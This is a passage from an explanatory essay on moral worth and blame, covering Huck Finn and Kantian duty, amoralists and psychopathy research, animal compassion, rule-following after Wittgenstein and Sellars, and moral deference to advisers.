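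This seems the better verdict on Arpaly's version of the story. She compares Huck to a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates. Most of us think the student is a good person with bad theories, not a bad person who keeps doing good by luck. The Kantian accounts also have an awkward implication. McCarty holds that a wrong act can have moral worth if the agent does it because he believes it is his duty, so turning Jim in could have had moral worth, while saving him had none. Most philosophers avoid this by saying that only right acts can have moral worth, but they still have to deny Huck credit for saving Jim.

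A Kantian can reply that we may admire Huck's loyalty without giving him credit for doing *right*, which he wasn't trying to do. Acting on compassion against one's principles is not always impressive. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, wrote in his diaries about attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he regarded as weakness. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist his compassion and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. She does not think this act is praiseworthy in the way Huck's is, even if both act for the same reasons, because Goebbels usually suppressed his compassion with ease. Her definition still seems to leave him a little credit, which some readers will find hard to accept.

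### Whether caring about rightness is a fetish

In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argued that good people do not care about rightness in the way Kantian accounts seem to require. A desire to do what is right can mean either caring about things that are in fact morally important, such as honesty and the welfare of one's children, or wanting to do whatever turns out to be right. Smith thought good people have the first kind of desire. If someone had only the second kind and cared about his children just because caring for them turned out to be right, Smith would call this a fetish.

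Smith was arguing about how moral judgements move people to act, but his charge also applies to when people deserve credit. If the hospital visitor cares about his friend only as an opportunity to do right, there is something wrong with his motive. Arpaly finds a similar fault in Gustave Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who throws herself into charity after an affair ends badly and loses interest when the next lover arrives. She does good works because they are moral, but she seems to be drawn to the romance of morality.

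Sliwa, Hurka and others reply that a desire to do right need not be someone's only basic desire or the source of all the others. *From duty for the right reasons* (2018) describes a woman who wants to save some villagers and also wants to do the right thing. Having both desires does not make her fetishistic. A desire to do right is also useful when people don't yet know what is right. Suppose a man can't decide whether to move his confused mother into a nursing home against her wishes. Because he loves her, he is drawn to both options. If he stays up all night trying to work out what he ought to do, he wants to do what is right before he knows what that is, and few people would think less of him for it.

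The reply shows that a person can care about rightness without any moral fault, but not that they *must* care about it to deserve credit. A mother who runs into the road to pull a stranger's child away from a car may be thinking only of the child.

### What it means to do right by accident

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that nobody deserves credit for doing the right thing by accident. If someone falls from a balcony and lands on a passer-by, the passer-by earns no praise for breaking the fall. In Isserow's next example, a man saves a woman only because she owes him money. He intends to save her, so the rescue is no accident, but given his motive, it is an accident that he does what is *right*.

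On one definition, a right act is not accidental if the agent's motive would also have led her to act rightly had circumstances been slightly different. Sliwa relies on something like this definition when she asks what Jean would have done about the ex-boyfriend.

But one of Arpaly's examples suggests that reliability isn't enough. In a world where an invisible hand ensured that the pursuit of profit always led to right acts, the self-interested shopkeeper would be perfectly reliable, but he would still deserve no credit for his honest prices.

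Reliability does not seem necessary for moral credit either. Markovits gives the example of a dog-lover who risks her life to save a group of strangers, but who would have saved her dog instead if it had also been in danger. That preference may reveal something about her character, but it hardly cancels the credit for what she did. Under what Isserow calls the pertinence constraint, only the motives that actually led to the act should count.

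Sliwa tries to satisfy both requirements by appealing to knowledge. If Jean knows that driving her friend is right, she couldn't easily have been mistaken about it, and we need not ask about her character in general. Isserow objects that this makes credit too hard to earn. She imagines John, who sees a child drowning but is unsure whether he ought to risk his life, since he may have duties to himself. He reasonably thinks it slightly more likely than not that he ought to save her, so he jumps in and rescues her. John does not *know* that this is right, so Sliwa's account would deny him credit.

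On Sliwa's view, a person can sometimes deserve credit for part of what they do. Peter researches charities carefully, but the one he donates to makes a famine worse. He may still deserve credit for setting aside some of his income and following expert advice. Partial credit doesn't help much in John's case, because it would be odd to praise him for looking out to sea and swimming towards the child but not for saving her.

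Isserow thinks that what an agent would have done in other circumstances matters only as evidence of her actual motives. Suppose a woman dives into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. It is irrelevant that she wouldn't have done it for a Great Dane. But if she wouldn't have done it without an audience, that matters, because it shows she wanted applause.

On Isserow's own account, a right act is no accident if the agent meets two conditions. She must care for its own sake either about the act's being right or about the features that make it right, and she must bring the act about competently. Cara meets the first condition but fails the second. She wants to do her duty but has no idea whether it includes giving to famine relief, so she tosses a coin and gives because it lands tails. She gets no credit because she has no justification for believing that giving is right, whereas John gets credit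 because he has such a justification.

This improves on a simple test of reliability, but it has difficulty with Huck's case. Isserow says that an agent who responds to right-making features must plausibly be justified in believing that she ought to act as she does. Huck believes that he ought *not* to help Jim. Perhaps it is enough that what he has noticed about Jim would justify him in believing that he ought to help, if he ever came to believe it. Isserow could accept this, since she allows compassion to provide justification, but it stretches the idea of competence to cover a boy who thinks he is acting wrongly.

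Other defenders of the right-reasons account keep the demand for reliability in some form. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, appeals to conditional reasons. Applied to Jean, this would mean that sparing her friend embarrassment is a reason to act only if nobody gets badly hurt. If she treats it that way, it would never lead her to murder. Fearnley argues that anyone who accepts the right-reasons account should add a requirement about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The difficulty is choosing circumstances that rule out the fearful shopkeeper but not the dog-lover.

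### The correct change again

The fearful shopkeeper, the clerk and the vending machine deserve no moral credit on any of the main accounts. The accounts differ on what the fair shopkeeper must have in mind to deserve credit.

| Who gives the change | Acting from duty | Responding to what makes the act right | Knowing and caring that the act is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair shopkeeper | Yes, if he pays because it is his duty; no, if he just likes treating children well | Yes, because he pays her what is hers out of concern for fairness | Yes, if he knows that paying is right and this helps to move him |
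| Fearful shopkeeper | No, because he pays for his own advantage | No, because his reputation isn't what makes paying right | No, because he doesn't care whether paying is right |
| Clerk | No, because he follows the till and gives no thought to duty | No, because the child's claim to the money plays no part | No, because he never considers whether paying is right |
| Vending machine | No, because it has no will | No, because it doesn't act for reasons | No, because it neither knows nor cares about anything |

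## The difference between amoral and immoral conduct

A vending machine deserves no credit for giving the right change, and nobody would blame it for giving the wrong change. A shopkeeper who knowingly keeps a child's money acts immorally. If the machine keeps the money, its conduct is amoral, because it cannot recognise that the money belongs to the child.

Conduct is immoral if it violates a moral demand that the agent could have recognised. People often use the word more narrowly, for doing what one believes to be wrong. But on that definition, Huck acts immorally when he protects Jim, and a slave-catcher with a clear conscience does nothing immoral when he returns Jim to slavery. The broader definition avoids both results if the slave-catcher could have seen what was wrong with slavery. It is hard to know whether someone could have seen this when their whole society approved of slavery.

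### Two senses of "amoral"

"Amoral" can describe a being that lacks the capacity for moral judgement, like a shark that bites a swimmer or an infant who pokes his sister in the eye. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. The word can also describe an adult who has this capacity and knows what he morally ought to do, but doesn't care.

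Incapacity removes blame because blaming someone implies that he should have taken a certain consideration into account. We can't expect this of the infant, so we move his hand away and perhaps begin to teach him. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted such cases with ordinary excuses. If a man treads on your hand because someone pushed him, you stop resenting what he did, but you still regard him as someone you could resent. With a very young child, resentment is out of place altogether. (An adult who drinks until he can't judge anything is different, since we can blame him for the drinking.)

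Indifference doesn't remove blame in the same way. A con man who knows that robbing pensioners is wrong, but considers this unimportant, can still recognise the moral demand he is violating. People blame him in large part for not caring.

Morality requires the con man to leave the pensioners' savings alone, and he could do that out of fear of prison. Ross's claim that nobody can produce a motive at will therefore doesn't excuse him, even if he can't make himself care. This assumes that he can still understand why he should leave the money alone. If someone cared so little about other people that he couldn't see their losses as a reason for anything, his indifference would be hard to distinguish from incapacity.

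### Knowing and not caring

Philosophers call a person who is indifferent to morality an "amoralist". Bernard Williams described one in *Morality* (1972) and argued that such a person is harder to imagine than he seems. If the amoralist resembles a film gangster, he cares about somebody, perhaps his mother. He already understands the thought that someone needs help, and has acted on it. Williams thought this man could come to care about more people by extending this sympathy, without acquiring a completely new way of thinking. If he has no sympathy for anyone, he is a psychopath, and Williams did not think our inability to argue him into morality would tell us much about morality.

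Later philosophers have asked whether someone can sincerely judge that an act is wrong and be wholly unmoved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), *internalists* hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has at least some motivation to do it. The motivation may be weak, and a stronger desire may override it. Most internalists allow exceptions for depression and weakness of will. *Externalists* hold that a moral judgement motivates only people who have a suitable desire, such as a desire to be moral.

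Michael Smith defended internalism by asking what happens when people change their minds. If a woman who regularly protests outside an abortion clinic loses an argument and concludes that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Smith thought internalism explains this easily, whereas externalists have to suppose that she has a general desire to do whatever turns out to be right, a desire he called a fetish.

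David Brink answered that moral motivation can be reliable without being necessary. If nearly everyone feels some sympathy for others, nearly everyone will have some desire to do what they think is right, but an amoralist is still possible. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists also cite psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples of people whose moral judgements don't move them.

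Internalists usually reply that the amoralist isn't really making a moral judgement. R. M. Hare thought that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. A criminal who wants a lighter sentence may use the word this way when he tells the judge he knows that what he did was "wrong". Smith compared the amoralist to a person blind from birth who uses a machine that detects colours through the skin, and so applies the word "red" as accurately as anyone else. Some would still deny that she had mastered the concept of red. If they are right, the amoralist's accurate use of "wrong" doesn't prove that he has mastered the concept of wrongness.

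This reply is less convincing when applied to a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and the poor because she thinks she ought to, and then decides that she has done enough. She still believes that she ought to help, but the belief no longer motivates her, and it would be strange to claim that she has forgotten what "ought" means. Some internalists have therefore adopted a weaker thesis called deferred internalism, on which a moral judgement must either motivate the person or be connected to other moral judgements that do, such as ones she made in the past. Others hold that a person's belief counts as moral if similar beliefs motivate the people in her community. An amoralist could easily meet that condition if he lived among people who were motivated by such beliefs.

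Adina Roskies argued that people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are "walking counterexamples" to internalism. They reason normally about moral questions but often fail to act on their answers. They also lack the change in skin conductance that most people show when they see something emotionally charged, which Roskies took as evidence that they lack motivation. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that these patients may be motivated, or may be using moral words only to report what others consider right or wrong, without making the judgment themselves.

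The dispute matters less to blame than one might expect. If internalists are right, the con man who feels nothing has not sincerely judged that robbing pensioners is wrong. But he may still have been able to make that judgement, and people who avoid thinking about a moral question are often to blame for that. To excuse him, we need evidence that he lacks the capacity to make such judgements.

### Hitting a child and wearing pyjamas to school

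Psychopathy seems to be the best real test case for whether an adult of normal intelligence can lack the capacity for moral judgement. Psychopaths, whom psychologists diagnose with a standard checklist, typically reason normally and know the rules, but they often break them and feel no guilt or remorse.

Much of the evidence comes from a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, an experimenter describes an act, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks the child whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at another school, and why. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if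 the school permitted it.

In 1995, James Blair tested whether offenders in British institutions distinguished breaking moral rules from breaking conventional ones, such as school rules. All twenty faced charges of murder or manslaughter. The ten non-psychopathic offenders made the distinction, but the ten psychopaths treated both kinds of act alike. Blair found something similar in 1997 when he compared children with psychopathic tendencies to children with other emotional and behavioural problems. Many philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't understand what makes moral rules different from school rules.

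However, the psychopaths tended to make the mistake of saying that *everything* would be wrong even with permission. If they had thought that all rules were mere conventions, they should have said that hitting would be fine with permission. Blair suggested that the prisoners were trying to look reformed in the hope of an early release. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood.

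Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. To remove the incentive to condemn everything, they told the offenders that exactly half of the listed acts would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out which. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

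This study is larger and better designed than Blair's, but it may not have tested the same thing. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that Blair asked offenders for their own opinions, while the new task asked them what normal people would think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns without agreeing. Telling the offenders how many acts belonged in each group also made the task easier, and Levy reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers. The component of psychopathy that concerns shallow emotions did predict worse performance. Levy thinks we should expect this if clever psychopaths work out how other people use the word "wrong" and the rest have to rely on their own judgement.

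Other studies have used moral dilemmas, which usually ask whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. Cima and her colleagues (2010) found that psychopathic patients in the Netherlands showed the same pattern of judgements as other people, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, researchers asked 102 students whether it was acceptable to cause the harm and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Few of these students can have been psychopaths, and their answers about imaginary cases had no real consequences. The result still fits the idea that someone can share other people's moral judgements without being motivated by them.

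Not all the evidence supports this view. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that asked some participants what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong tentatively concluded in a 2013 review that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgements are "subtle", much more so than their behaviour would suggest.

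It is also doubtful that Turiel's task identifies moral judgements at all. Someone who believes that acts are wrong only because God forbids them thinks that morality depends on an authority, but she can surely make moral judgements. And the rule against punching people is a moral one, even though a boxer's consent makes it permissible to punch him. A psychopath might therefore fail the task and still be able to judge that something is wrong, or pass it having only learned what to say.

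### Whether psychopaths deserve blame

In 2007, Levy argued from Blair's results that for psychopaths, stealing from someone or hurting them "is no more wrong than, say, double-parking". They would therefore deserve at most the kind of blame we give people who double-park. Fine and Kennett had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 and denied that such offenders are moral agents. All three think that people who aren't morally responsible aren't criminally responsible either, though a court could still have reason to detain them to protect others.

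Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols replied that we do blame and punish people for breaking conventional rules, so even a psychopath who sees all rules as conventional can deserve blame. Heidi Maibom similarly thinks psychopaths can deserve blame if they know that norms exist and that breaking them can bring punishment. Levy mentions the answer that we mostly blame queue-jumpers for inconveniencing people who were relying on the rule, which is a moral reason. If psychopaths cannot recognize such reasons, they deserve only as much blame as someone who breaks a rule of fashion.

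In his 2013 paper, Levy argues that psychopaths deserve much less blame even if they know what morality requires, because how much blame an action deserves depends partly on which moral reasons the agent disregarded. A psychopath in a slave-owning society who can't be bothered to help hunt down an escaped slave breaks what his neighbours regard as a moral rule, but he deserves no blame, because the rule isn't a genuine moral demand. To him, assaulting someone is the same, since it also breaks a rule that matters to other people but not to him. Levy concludes that the psychopath's blindness to the difference between the two cases excuses him in both.

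The example is ingenious, but the psychopath can see a difference between the two cases. When he assaults someone, he knows that he is causing pain. Levy replies that the psychopath doesn't ignore this pain *as* a distinctively moral reason. But Levy grades actions in the way Arpaly does, and she gives Huck credit for responding to Jim as a person, although Huck never thinks of this as a moral reason. If Huck can earn credit without thinking of his reason as moral, it is unclear why a psychopath can't earn blame in the same way. Perhaps the answer is that Huck sees what is important about Jim, while the psychopath sees his victim's pain as just another fact. One psychopathic rapist said he didn't really understand his victims' fear: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

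Levy also argues that some psychopaths don't understand what a person is. He thinks harming a person is especially serious because persons have plans, and that understanding this requires being able to relive one's past and imagine one's future. Some psychopaths seem bad at both. One prisoner said he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of them. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug.

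Levy accepts that this argument may not apply to psychopaths who successfully pursue long-term plans, and that if psychopathy comes in degrees, the excuse does too. Even impulsive offenders may understand more about other people's futures than he allows. A fraudster who persuades a widow to invest her savings for retirement relies on her having plans for that retirement.

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett compared psychopaths with autistic people to find out what psychopaths lack. She pointed out that many autistic people have difficulty telling what others are feeling but care a great deal about treating them properly, and may work out explicitly what they ought to do. If they can be conscientious moral agents, a lack of empathy can't be what prevents psychopaths from being moral agents. Kennett thought that these autistic people care about finding out what there is reason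 to do and acting on it, and that psychopaths don't. Her account is closer to Kant's view of morality than to David Hume's, which gives sympathy the central role. It would also explain why psychopaths so often ignore reasons that concern only their own futures.

The comparison depends on whether "empathy" means recognising that someone is upset or being troubled by it. Autistic people often have trouble recognising others' feelings, but many are very distressed by other people's suffering once they know about it, whereas a psychopath may read his victim's feelings well and not mind them. Blair also reported in 1996 that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional rules. A follower of Hume can therefore say that autistic people have the kind of empathy that morality needs. Kennett's comparison shows that people who are bad at reading others can still be moral agents, but it doesn't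 show that reason could be enough for moral agency without any feeling for others.

Present evidence does not justify excusing psychopaths as a group. Most of them can apparently tell which acts are wrong, and nobody has shown that they can't use this knowledge. There is a better case for blaming some of them less, since a person who has never been troubled by anyone's pain has to learn what others find obvious without that feeling to guide them.

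### Animals that act for moral reasons

In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands distinguishes moral *subjects* from moral *agents*. He calls a being a moral subject if moral reasons sometimes motivate it, and a moral agent only if it is also responsible for what it does. He argues that some animals may be moral subjects without being moral agents.

In an experiment published in 1964, Jules Masserman and his colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to pull chains for food, then arranged for one chain to give another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys came to prefer the chain that gave no shock, even though it delivered less food. One stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve. Rowlands thinks an animal can be moved by compassion in cases like this. Feeling compassion involves experiencing another creature's suffering as bad, so it provides a moral reason,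 even if the animal can't put that reason into words or question whether it is a good one.

Followers of Kant object that an animal is controlled by its desires if it can't step back and ask whether to act on them, so its kindness is no more moral than its hunger. Rowlands replies that stepping back doesn't guarantee control. If a person's desires can control her, so can whatever makes her approve or disapprove of them. The ability to reflect therefore can't be what makes a motive moral.

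This is a good reply to the claim that reflection gives us complete control over ourselves, but a Kantian doesn't need to claim that much. Unlike a monkey, a person who reflects can at least discover that her sympathy is leading her to help a thief.

The monkeys may also have just found the screaming unpleasant. Stopping a noise because it is unpleasant, as when someone turns off a car alarm, isn't compassion. To rule this out, we would want to know whether the monkeys would try to help a victim they could no longer hear, or would be content to move away from it. Arpaly had a similar doubt about a Huck who was merely soft-hearted.

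If the monkeys really were compassionate, it is puzzling that they deserve no credit, because they would have acted for the reason that made the act right, as Markovits requires. Rowlands can answer that credit also requires responsibility, which most philosophers assume without saying so because they are writing about adults. Or he could say that monkeys deserve a little credit but no blame. That wouldn't be absurd, since people praise toddlers for sharing long before they seriously blame them for not sharing.

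### Harm without a wrongdoer

It is terrible when a shark kills a swimmer, but it is less obvious whether the shark did something wrong, even though nobody wants to blame it.

On one view, when a shark kills a person, the death is bad but the shark does nothing wrong. Calling an act wrong means that the agent ought not to have done it, and "ought" doesn't apply to a shark because it can't recognise or follow a moral demand. For this reason, Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, held that a wolf doesn't violate the rights of the sheep it eats. Mill's link between wrongness and punishment also implies that the shark does no wrong, since it can't deserve punishment. We can still have good reason to prevent such harms, for example by clearing a beach when a shark is nearby.

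The other answer is that a victim can be wronged even though nobody could have known better. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a view like this in *Self-Defense* (1991). Suppose someone has secretly given a man a drug that drives him temporarily insane, and he tries to kill you. Most people think you may kill him if you have to, even though he isn't at fault, but that you may not kill an innocent bystander to save yourself. Thomson explained the difference by saying that the attacker will violate your right not to be killed unless you stop him. She said the same about a case in which someone has pushed an innocent man off a cliff. He will crush you unless you shift your awning, which will send him to his death on the road below.

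Michael Otsuka objected in 1994 that a falling man doesn't violate your rights any more than a falling stone does, because he isn't doing anything. He thought that killing the falling man, or even the drugged attacker, is as hard to justify as killing a bystander. Many people will find this too strict about the attacker, but the point about the stone is difficult to answer. If something can violate a right without exercising agency, it isn't clear why stones and sharks can't.

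The first answer is more plausible for sharks and infants. It doesn't rule out all blameless wrongdoing, because the fair shopkeeper with the faulty till can understand that the money is the child's and will want to return it when he finds out. The drugged man is harder to classify, because he can normally understand such things but can't during the attack. A psychopath who had never been capable of moral judgement would be more like the shark. On the first answer, the people he robbed would have suffered a misfortune but not a wrong. On Thomson's view, he could still have wronged them, even if he was not to blame.

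## Following a moral rule without moral judgement

Unlike the shark or the infant, the clerk can understand that the money belongs to the child, but he doesn't use that understanding. He reads a number off the till and counts out the coins. It is unclear whether this is a moral act or only one that fits a moral rule.

### Just acts and acting justly

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, held that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building. This seems circular, since someone who does just acts is presumably just already. Aristotle answered by comparing justice to grammar. A person can write a grammatical sentence by chance or because someone told him what to write, but he is a grammarian only if he writes it from his own knowledge of grammar.

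Virtue requires more than grammar does. What a craftsman makes is good or bad whatever his state of mind, but an act can be just without the agent's doing it justly. Aristotle gave three conditions for acting justly:

1. The agent must have knowledge.
2. He must choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.
3. He must act from a firm and unchangeable character.

The clerk knows that he is giving change, and nobody is forcing him. Giving the child what is hers is a just act, but he doesn't do it justly because he doesn't choose it for its own sake. He would round her change down if the shop's rule required it.

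The third condition is stricter than most modern accounts of moral credit. Markovits's dog-lover saves a group of strangers but would have abandoned them for her dog, so her character may not be firm enough for Aristotle. He and Markovits need not disagree about her, because Aristotle asks what makes a person virtuous, while Markovits asks when a single act deserves credit.

Aristotle also had a reason to value just acts by people who are not yet just, since no one can become good without doing them. The clerk might therefore be learning to be just, though that depends on what he is practising. After thirty years of copying numbers from a display, he may have acquired only the habit of copying them.

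### Which rule is the clerk following?

Suppose someone writes the numbers 2, 4, 8. If she is doubling, the next number is 16. If she is adding 2, then 4, then 6, it is 14. She could also be using the formula 2ⁿ + 14(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), where n is the position in the series. The second part is zero for the first three positions, so the formula also gives 2, 4 and 8, but its fourth number is 100. By replacing the 14 with another number, we can get any fourth number we like. Writing out more of the series doesn't settle which rule she is following, because we can construct formulas like this for any finite list.

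The clerk's record is also a finite list. If nobody has ever paid him with a large banknote, his behaviour fits the rule "give the change the till shows" and the rule "give the change the till shows, but keep a coin back from anyone who pays with a large banknote" equally well.

Asking him which rule he has in mind may not settle the matter, for a reason Ludwig Wittgenstein explained in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is continuing in the same way. He took "add 2" to mean what we would mean by "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". The teacher could give him a second rule for interpreting the first, but he might misinterpret that one as well.

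In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about an individual makes it true that she meant one rule and not another. We can't appeal to what she is disposed to do, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a rule has to determine what counts as a mistake. On Kripke's reading, we can say that someone follows a rule only because she belongs to a community whose members check her answers against their own.

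Other readers, including John McDowell, think Wittgenstein was rejecting the assumption that leads to this scepticism, which is that following a rule always involves interpreting it. Wittgenstein wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that we show it in what we call obeying the rule or going against it. People who have learned a practice follow its rules without interpreting them, and correct each other when somebody goes wrong.

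Either way, someone who follows a rule can get it wrong by a standard she accepts. If the clerk misreads a 7 as a 1 and the child's mother points it out, he will say that he made a mistake and hand over the rest. A vending machine with the wrong coins in it does neither. So the clerk follows a rule, even though he doesn't think about it. Wittgenstein said that he obeyed rules "blindly", and the fair shopkeeper probably counts out change without much thought on a busy morning. The shopkeeper differs from the clerk in the standard by which he would correct himself. If the display is wrong, the shopkeeper will regard the sum it shows as a mistake, whereas the clerk will think he has done his job.

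### Behaviour that a rule has shaped

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought there was a middle case between happening to conform to a rule and obeying a rule one has in mind. Learning a language can't mean learning to obey rules for using words, because the learner would already need a language to understand the rules. So rules must be able to shape what people do in some other way.

Sellars called this middle category "pattern-governed" behaviour. Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes Sellars's 1974 definition, under which such behaviour exhibits a pattern because selection has reinforced the tendency to produce it and extinguished the tendency to depart from it. The agent need not intend the pattern. One of Sellars's examples was the dance by which bees direct each other to food. The dance has this form because bees that danced this way did better, not because any bee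 tries to get the steps right.

Parents can shape a child's behaviour to fit a rule, as natural selection shaped the bees'. If they praise a small girl whenever she shares her toys and scold her whenever she grabs, she may come to share reliably before she has any idea why she should. It is no coincidence that she does what the rule requires, because her parents had the rule in mind when they trained her, but the rule is not her own reason for sharing.

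Her sharing therefore isn't accidental in the ordinary sense, but it isn't clearly to her credit either. She resembles Arpaly's self-interested shopkeeper in the world where an invisible hand guarantees that pursuing profit leads to right acts. Both reliably do the right thing, but not because they understand why it is right. The clerk may have got his habits in much the same way, if a manager shouted at him whenever the till came up short. Unlike the small girl, he could ask whether the shop's rule is a good one.

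### Doing right because someone said so

Suppose a shop assistant wants to do the right thing but doesn't know whether she has to give a child the full change. She asks a friend whose judgement she trusts. The friend says yes without explaining why, and the assistant gives the child the full change. Unlike the clerk, she cares about acting rightly, but she has left the moral judgement to someone else.

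Philosophers call this moral deference. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) explains why it seems odd. If you are wondering whether to eat meat, nobody minds if you take a friend's word that animals can suffer. Taking her word that eating them is wrong seems different, even if she is right and you would come to know it that way.

Hills's own explanation is that we should aim at moral *understanding*, which requires more than knowledge. Let p be the claim that it would be wrong to short-change the child, and q the fact that the money is hers. To understand why p is true, a person must judge that p and that q is the reason for it. She must also, in suitable circumstances, be able to do six things:

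1. follow someone else's explanation of why short-changing the child would be wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the fact that the money is the child's that it would be wrong to keep it;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, for example that it would be wrong to keep a coat a customer left behind;
5. give the right reason when told that it would be wrong to short-change the child;
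6. give the right reason when told that it would be wrong to keep the coat.

A friend can easily tell the assistant that p and that q is the reason. But someone who has only memorised this reason may not know what to do about the coat. Hills thinks people have to acquire the six abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, and usually can't get them by being told.

Hills then argues that moral credit requires understanding. She agrees with Arpaly and Markovits that credit depends on acting for the reasons that make an act right. Paying the child is right because the money belongs to the child, but the assistant pays because her friend said so. The assistant's motives are better than the fearful shopkeeper's, and her act is right, but on Hills's view it has no moral worth.

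Hills accepts that people should sometimes defer to others' moral judgement. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising the less obvious cases. He would do better to believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why. Hills compares people like Peter to someone with a weakness for wine. A temperate person would drink one glass, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to imitate her.

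### Whether knowledge is enough

Sliwa, who holds that credit requires moral knowledge and a concern to do right, thinks the assistant can deserve credit. If the friend is trustworthy, the assistant knows that paying is right, and she pays because she cares about doing right. In Sliwa's view, deference seems odd only because of other features of the usual examples. An adult who has to ask whether killing innocent people is wrong disturbs us, but the fault is her ignorance, not her asking. We also wonder how anyone could identify a reliable adviser on the ethics of eating meat when people disagree so much, and we suspect some people who seek advice of avoiding responsibility.

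Sliwa (2015), in *Praise without Perfection*, also argues that advice creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks credit depends on right-making reasons. If those reasons are defined strictly, people who seek and follow moral advice deserve no praise, but if they are defined more loosely, some wrong acts by unsavoury characters have moral worth. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, rather than something over and above knowledge. She also argues that Hills's list leaves out what people learn from their own experience. Someone who has lost a parent may know how to treat a grieving friend without being able to explain it.

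Markovits ties moral credit to acting for the reasons that make an action right, but she also thinks people can earn it when they defer to someone else's judgement. If a doctor with good evidence tells me to take a medicine, her advice gives me a good reason to take it, and I can act for that reason. The same might be true of moral advice. Hills replies that this makes it hard to say what the adviser has that the person she advises lacks. The objection is fair, but Markovits could answer that the adviser deserves credit for her good judgement and the person she advises deserves credit for acting on it.

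Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, argues that a person can deserve moral credit for doing the right thing without knowing that it is right. In one example, William has lent Ava a weapon and is pounding on her door, demanding it back. She texts her rabbi, a reliable adviser, that William might hurt someone but that the weapon is his property, and asks whether it would be right to return it. The rabbi answers "No", and she keeps it. Beth then faces the same situation with William's other weapon and sends the same text. But a thief has just stolen the rabbi's phone, and he decides by coin flip to answer "No" as well. Beth has a justified true belief that she should keep the weapon, but she doesn't know it, because the coin could have landed the other way. Sinhababu thinks the two women deserve equal credit, since the only difference between them is a theft that neither could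 have known about.

Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, agrees that the two are equal if they accept the answer without reflection, but thinks neither then deserves credit, because both have given up their moral autonomy to someone fallible. If they do reflect, they will ask for reasons, and the thief will either give himself away or show that he knows enough about morality to be worth trusting.

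Huang's reply changes the example, since nobody in the original asks a second question. The appeal to fallibility would also count against Ava relying on her own judgement, which is fallible too. A better reply to Sinhababu would be that Ava and Beth are hardly deferring. Each has already identified the danger and the claim of ownership, and needs help only with deciding which matters more. They could probably do most of what is on Hills's list. If they deserve credit, it may be for responding to the danger. In that case, we could infer little from their example about the assistant, who had no idea why she should pay.

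Deference can also lead to understanding. Robert Howell worries that a belief taken from someone else may remain isolated from a person's feelings and other beliefs, so that she knows she ought to give to the needy but isn't moved to. Hills answers that this needn't happen, and that trusting a reliable adviser may be the first step towards a more integrated outlook. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further, arguing that testimony can be a source of understanding when the speaker and the listener cooperate. For example, the assistant's friend could have asked her whose money it was.

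Aristotle quotes a similar ranking of people from the poet Hesiod. In it, the best man knows things for himself, the man who listens to good advice is still good, and the man who does neither is useless.

### Whether morality fits into rules

The clerk and the assistant both rely on someone else having already found the right answer. If moral philosophers could write down the correct rules once and for all, anyone who could read might not need moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* says that many theorists have seen finding such principles, or a single ultimate one, as their central task.

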